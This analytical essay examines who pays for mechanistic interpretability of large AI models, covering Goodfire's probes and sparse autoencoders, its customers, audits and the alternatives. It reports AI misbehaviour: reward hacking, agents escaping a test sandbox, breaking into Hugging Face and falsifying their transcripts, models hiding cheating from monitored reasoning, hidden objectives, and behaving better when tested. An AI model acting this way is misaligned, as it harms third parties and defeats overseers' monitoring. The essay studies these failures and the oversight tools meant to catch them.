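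The clinicians in the *JAMA* study saw similar maps and mostly did not benefit from them. They had one patient at a time and could not edit an X-ray and rerun the model, whereas DeGrave and colleagues had thousands of images, the models themselves and months to work on them. The researchers who found the asthma rule worked under similar conditions. They could read the whole model, knew how hospitals treat asthmatics and had the authority to choose a different model.

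## Who pays for interpretability of large AI models

The main buyers of mechanistic interpretability are organizations that train their own large models. They can examine those models as freely as the researchers who found the COVID-19 shortcuts and the asthma rule could examine theirs. The best-funded seller is Goodfire, a startup founded in June 2024 by two former recruiting-software executives and a former Google DeepMind researcher.

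### What is for sale

As a neural network processes text, an image or DNA, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability products work mostly on these numbers.

A probe reads one concept from a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating, for instance by finding the answer key. The researchers built it by comparing a model's average activations on simple code examples with and without cheating. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) with cheating and (1, 2) without. The difference is (2, −1). A simple probe multiplies each new activation by the matching number and adds the results, so (4, 1) scores 7 and suggests cheating, while (1, 3) scores −1 and does not. A probe shows only that a concept is present,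 whereas a reason code shows what lowered an applicant's score. If a language model assessed the car loan, a probe might show that its activations encoded the applicant's sex, but not whether this counted against her.

A second kind of product splits the activations into separate concepts, called features, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. This is difficult because a model represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer, so each activation plays a part in many of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions *dᵢ* and rewrites each list of activations *a* as a sum of a few of them. It minimizes

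|*a* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* (never negative) and a larger *λ* forces the tool to use fewer features. A person or another AI then looks at the text that activates a feature most strongly and gives it a label. According to Contrary Research, a firm that profiles startups, Goodfire's features for one of Meta's Llama models included "conciseness" and "technical explanation". A lender picks its reason codes from phrases that people wrote in advance, whereas a feature's label is a guess that somebody makes afterwards and may get wrong.

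Other tools trace or alter a model's computation. In one demonstration that Contrary Research describes, Goodfire turned down a model's features for celebrities, and the model could then produce little more about Brad Pitt than that he was "a very interesting character". The change is evidence that those features affected the output, which a probe alone cannot provide. Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reports that Goodfire also traced unwanted behavior to individual examples in Ai2's openly published training data and tested fixes. These tools help a developer change the model, whereas reason codes are supposed to help an applicant change her own record.

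Goodfire now packages all this as Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as including an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. According to Verdantix, a research firm, individual researchers can download Silico, companies can install it on their own systems, and Goodfire also does some consulting. However, the customer needs access to the model's activations. A bank that rents a closed language model over the internet does not have that access, so it could not use Silico on that model.

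### Where the money comes from

The biggest spenders are probably the research teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none of the three companies publishes an interpretability budget. Some of the work has clearly paid for itself. In January 2026 Google DeepMind described probes it had put into Gemini to detect misuse. Anthropic described a filter against dangerous requests that used probes to screen every conversation and a larger classifier only when needed. This filter used about one fortieth as much computing power as one that ran a full classifier on everything.

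Grants are smaller and easier to find. In February 2025 the foundation then called Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for AI safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved studying models' internals. The US National Science Foundation has given $9 million to a project at Northeastern University that lets outside researchers run experiments inside large open models. Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund in 2025 for alignment research, including interpretability. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an interpretability program led by the military research agency DARPA, which had already run a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

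Investors have provided more money than any of these grants. Goodfire had already raised $59 million when SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported in February that a new round valued the company at $1.25 billion. Anthropic is among its earlier investors. Goodfire's rivals have raised much less. Contrary Research lists Tilde, with $8 million, and Wisent, with at most £500,000.

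None of this money is revenue from customers, and Goodfire gave no sales figure when it announced the $150 million. Its old price list suggests that selling access by the token (a word fragment) could not have justified the valuation. In 2025, according to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for its larger model and limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the full limit all year would have paid about $50,000 for about 26 billion tokens. Goodfire would have needed thousands of such customers or much bigger contracts, though large customers could presumably negotiate a higher limit.

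The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports an even larger figure. According to the article, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be worth more as an independent company. Five billion dollars would have been four times the February valuation. But the price would also have covered hiring scarce researchers and keeping them from competitors, so it is a poor measure of what the explanations themselves are worth.

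### What the customers bought

Goodfire names more of its customers than most companies in the field do. It calls many of them partners and does not publish what they paid, so some may have paid little or nothing.

| Customer | What Goodfire supplied | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten, a Japanese internet company | Probes that find personal data in text its AI agents handle | Cheaper monitoring |
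| Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit | Features of Evo 2, a model of DNA | Scientific discovery |
| Prima Mente, a biotechnology company | Analysis of a model of chemical marks on DNA | Scientific discovery |
| Mayo Clinic | Analysis of genomics models | Scientific discovery, perhaps some checking of predictions |
| Radical AI, a materials company | Research partnership | Scientific discovery |
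| Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which test AI models | Access to Goodfire's earlier tool, Ember | Research and safety testing |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Embedded researchers and the use of Goodfire's platform | Debugging and monitoring of training |

None of these customers is known to have bought interpretability to meet a legal duty to explain. Rakuten comes closest because it handles personal data and is subject to privacy laws, but those laws don't require it to know how its model recognizes an address. Goodfire has also worked in financial services, where the duty to give reasons is oldest. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, partners at one of Goodfire's investors, describe that work as "highly targeted and efficient model tuning".

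The Rakuten purchase is the easiest to price. The usual alternative is to have a second language model check every message for personal data. Goodfire reports that its probes performed about as well for between one fifteenth and one five-hundredth of the cost. If the second model costs $100,000 a month, a 15-fold saving is worth about $93,000 a month and a 500-fold saving about $99,800, so either would cover a $500,000 development cost in under six months. A company with a monitoring bill of $1,000 a month would need more than 40 years to recover the same amount.

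It is less clear that customers need Goodfire's more elaborate methods. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features worked much better than other probes when Rakuten moved from artificial training examples to real messages. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had found in March 2025 that such probes did worse than simple ones at detecting harmful requests, and partly for that reason cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The two tests used different data, so both results may be right. Simple probes are easy to build with free software, so if they are often good enough, Goodfire will find it hard to charge much for probes.

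Scientific customers want interpretability to extract new knowledge from a model, which no lender or hospital wanted from an explanation. A model trained on DNA, for example, may have learned biology that nobody knows yet. Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Evo 2 and found features matching known parts of genomes, such as the boundaries of protein-coding regions. This showed mainly that the method could recover what biologists already knew. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that analysis of Prima Mente's model revealed a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In this case the product is the explanation itself, and its value depends on whether the biomarkers reliably detect the disease in patients. Laboratory tests would expose a false explanation, so these buyers can check what they bought better than a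 refused applicant can check the reasons for a refusal.

### What happened to the earlier vendors

An older group of companies tried to sell explanations of ordinary machine-learning models, and most of them ended up selling something else.

TruEra, founded in 2019, began with software for explaining and testing models like those banks use. It then moved to testing applications built on language models, and in 2024 the data company Snowflake bought its monitoring platform. Fiddler, whose co-founder Krishna Gade had worked on explaining Facebook's news feed to users, is still independent but now mainly sells monitoring and safety filters for language models and AI agents. Arthur, which took part in the FinRegLab project along with Fiddler, launched a filter for language models in 2023 and later gave away its main monitoring software. DarwinAI, a Canadian company that started out explaining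 neural networks, switched to inspecting circuit boards before Apple bought it in early 2024.

Monitoring has also been a risky business. WhyLabs, which specialized in it, shut down in 2025 and released its code for free. In March 2025, the computing company CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, a maker of monitoring dashboards that Contrary Research treats as a competitor of Goodfire.

The vendors had to compete with free tools such as SHAP. Customers also tend to need an explanation only once, when they approve a model or investigate a complaint, whereas monitoring gives them a reason to renew every year. The companies that kept charging for explanations usually attached them to something the customer needed anyway, as Zest AI does with its credit models. Goodfire seems to have learned from this. It calls Silico a platform for "intentional model design", and its product pages advertise better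 predictions and fewer failures as well as understanding.

### What else the same buyer could purchase

A company worried about its AI misbehaving has several alternatives to looking inside it.

Outside researchers can evaluate a model's behavior without a theory of how it works. OpenAI has arranged for such testing on a fairly large scale. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. The main weakness of tests is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

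Output monitoring software records what an AI agent does and flags anything suspicious. It works with rented models as well as a company's own, so it has far more potential customers than interpretability tools do. TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith* reports that, according to LangChain, over 7,000 organizations use its software to run, test or govern agents. Goodfire has named only about ten customers. LangChain's round was also twice the size of Goodfire's, though both are investment, not revenue.

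**Insurance.** Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and newer companies sell cover for mistakes by chatbots and agents. An insurer needs to know how often a system fails and what each failure costs. It can learn both from tests and claims without understanding how the system works. Insurance could create demand for interpretability if insurers offered discounts for it, as some do for burglar alarms. They would first need evidence that companies that use interpretability probes have fewer claims.

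Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it. This is the cheapest way to gain insight into a model because it produces the text anyway. A serious incident in 2026 showed both the value and the limits of reading this reasoning.

In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That system was not running at the time. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation," "interpretability" and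 "mechanistic" and found none of them.

He sees this as a reason to read models' internals, because the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But he also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These techniques struggle with long episodes involving hundreds of agents, so a buyer who had to choose one product after that summer could reasonably have picked a monitor of written reasoning.

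How developers monitor models may be changing. Goodfire reported in a September paper that its probes detected cheating that monitors of written reasoning had missed. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. Its definition was broad and included copying a solution from memory, so the figures don't mean that most attempts involved anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Still, a developer who already reads the written reasoning can add a probe for very little money, and the two methods fail for different reasons. A model that learns to leave cheating out of its written reasoning may still represent the concept of cheating in its activations.

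### Whether outside audits require interpretability

Regulation could directly create demand for interpretability if it required auditors to examine models' internals. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted outside audits under the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the White House. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to hire auditors, a month before minimum standards for their internal controls were due.

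OpenAI's program best shows what such an audit may include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering outsiders access to its source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

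Only Goodfire is specifically assigned to analyze what happens inside the models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The other three can do their jobs with tests, training records and transcripts. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Probes might help with that, but so might reading the model's written reasoning.

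There is no sign so far that the audits must include interpretability evidence. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The standards due in January could change this, though a regulator would find it hard to require a method whose own developers consider it unready for the most important cases.

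The assessors also have less power than an insurance reviewer, who can delay a new price. NPR reports that they can publish only after OpenAI has removed confidential information, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo did negotiate the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which would at least let readers know when a reassuring report rests on little evidence.

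### The case for carrying over the lesson

Lenders, insurers and hospitals mostly paid for explanations when somebody with power over them insisted, or when the explanations came with a product they wanted anyway. Górski observed that financial institutions are much less motivated to explain their models without legislation. The same may be true for large AI models, where almost no legislation supports interpretability. US bank supervisors have even left generative AI out of their guidance on models. If a rule did arrive, Edelman's work on employers suggests that companies could set up interpretability teams and publish attractive pictures of features, and that auditors could come to accept these as evidence of safety without asking whether anybody had used them to find a fault.

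Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give a more technical reason for doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or the brain, whose behavior nobody can reduce to a mechanism short enough for a person to follow. They write that more than a decade of well-funded work has produced little that developers can use, and cite Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders as one example. If they are right, a buyer who asks for full understanding cannot get it at any price, and will get a partial account that looks complete.

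The customer list gives this argument some support. Rakuten bought a cheap detector, and would presumably have been just as satisfied with one that nobody could interpret if it worked on real messages. But Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to working out a model's mechanism piece by piece. They favor studying broad patterns in its activations, which is roughly what a probe does. So they would expect Goodfire's work on probes to do better than the rest of its business, not the whole market to fail.

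### The case that large models are different

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known argument for expecting private demand. Amodei wants interpretability to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027, and says Anthropic will try to use it for commercial advantage, particularly in industries that highly value explanations. He gives mortgage lending as an example, because lenders cannot legally use a model whose decisions they can't explain.

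That example fits the old pattern well. A mortgage lender that bought interpretability for this reason would be doing so to comply with the law, and would probably choose the cheapest method that produced four acceptable reasons. Amodei's argument that developers themselves need to find and fix problems is stronger, and experiments at Anthropic support it. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data also helped the successful teams, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone.

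A lender can often use a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one, as Cynthia Rudin recommends, but nobody can write a readable model that holds a conversation or repairs software. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained small language models with very few internal connections, which made some of their computations much easier to trace. They estimated that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. Because the difference is so large, almost every developer will keep the opaque model and look for tools to inspect it.

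This should help companies like Goodfire, but it also weakens any future rule. A regulator can credibly tell a lender to explain its model or go back to a scorecard. Telling an AI company the same thing would in effect ban its product, so the regulator may settle for tests and documents instead.

**Developers bear some of the consequences of failure.** A bank loses almost nothing when a refused applicant gets a misleading letter, whereas a developer whose agents attack another company faces investigations and bad publicity. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire during the summer of the Hugging Face breach suggest that these risks gave OpenAI a reason to want interpretability. The incentive is incomplete because the breach was of Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI's. As another example, Contrary Research cites an error in a 2023 demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot that wiped over $100 billion from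 the company's market value. Google had a reason to prevent that error, but having someone check the answer would have prevented it much more cheaply than studying Bard's activations.

A failed training run is a better example, since the developer bears nearly the whole loss. Suppose a run costs $100 million, and one in ten goes wrong in a way that a probe would reveal a fifth of the way through. Stopping then saves $80 million, so the probe is worth $8 million per run on average. If tests and written reasoning would have revealed three quarters of these problems just as early, the probe's value falls to $2 million per run. That is still 20 times what better decisions were worth each year to the invented bank, which explains why a developer might buy a probe even if no rule required it.

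**Interpretability may improve the product.** For lenders, explaining a model was mostly an extra cost, but Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, calls interpretability a way to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". The company reports that using a language model's internals during training halved its false statements. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that a model given feedback from its own internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials. These are a vendor's figures for selected projects, but customers can check them by comparing the model before and after the change. A developer that got such gains would pay for them as it pays for better data or faster chips.

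It would be paying for performance, though, and users would get a better model but not necessarily an explanation of anything it did. Using a probe to improve a model can also make the probe less reliable for checking that model. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A model could learn to evade a probe in the same way if developers rewarded it for not triggering the probe. Developers could keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking, but an outside auditor would then have to find out which ones.
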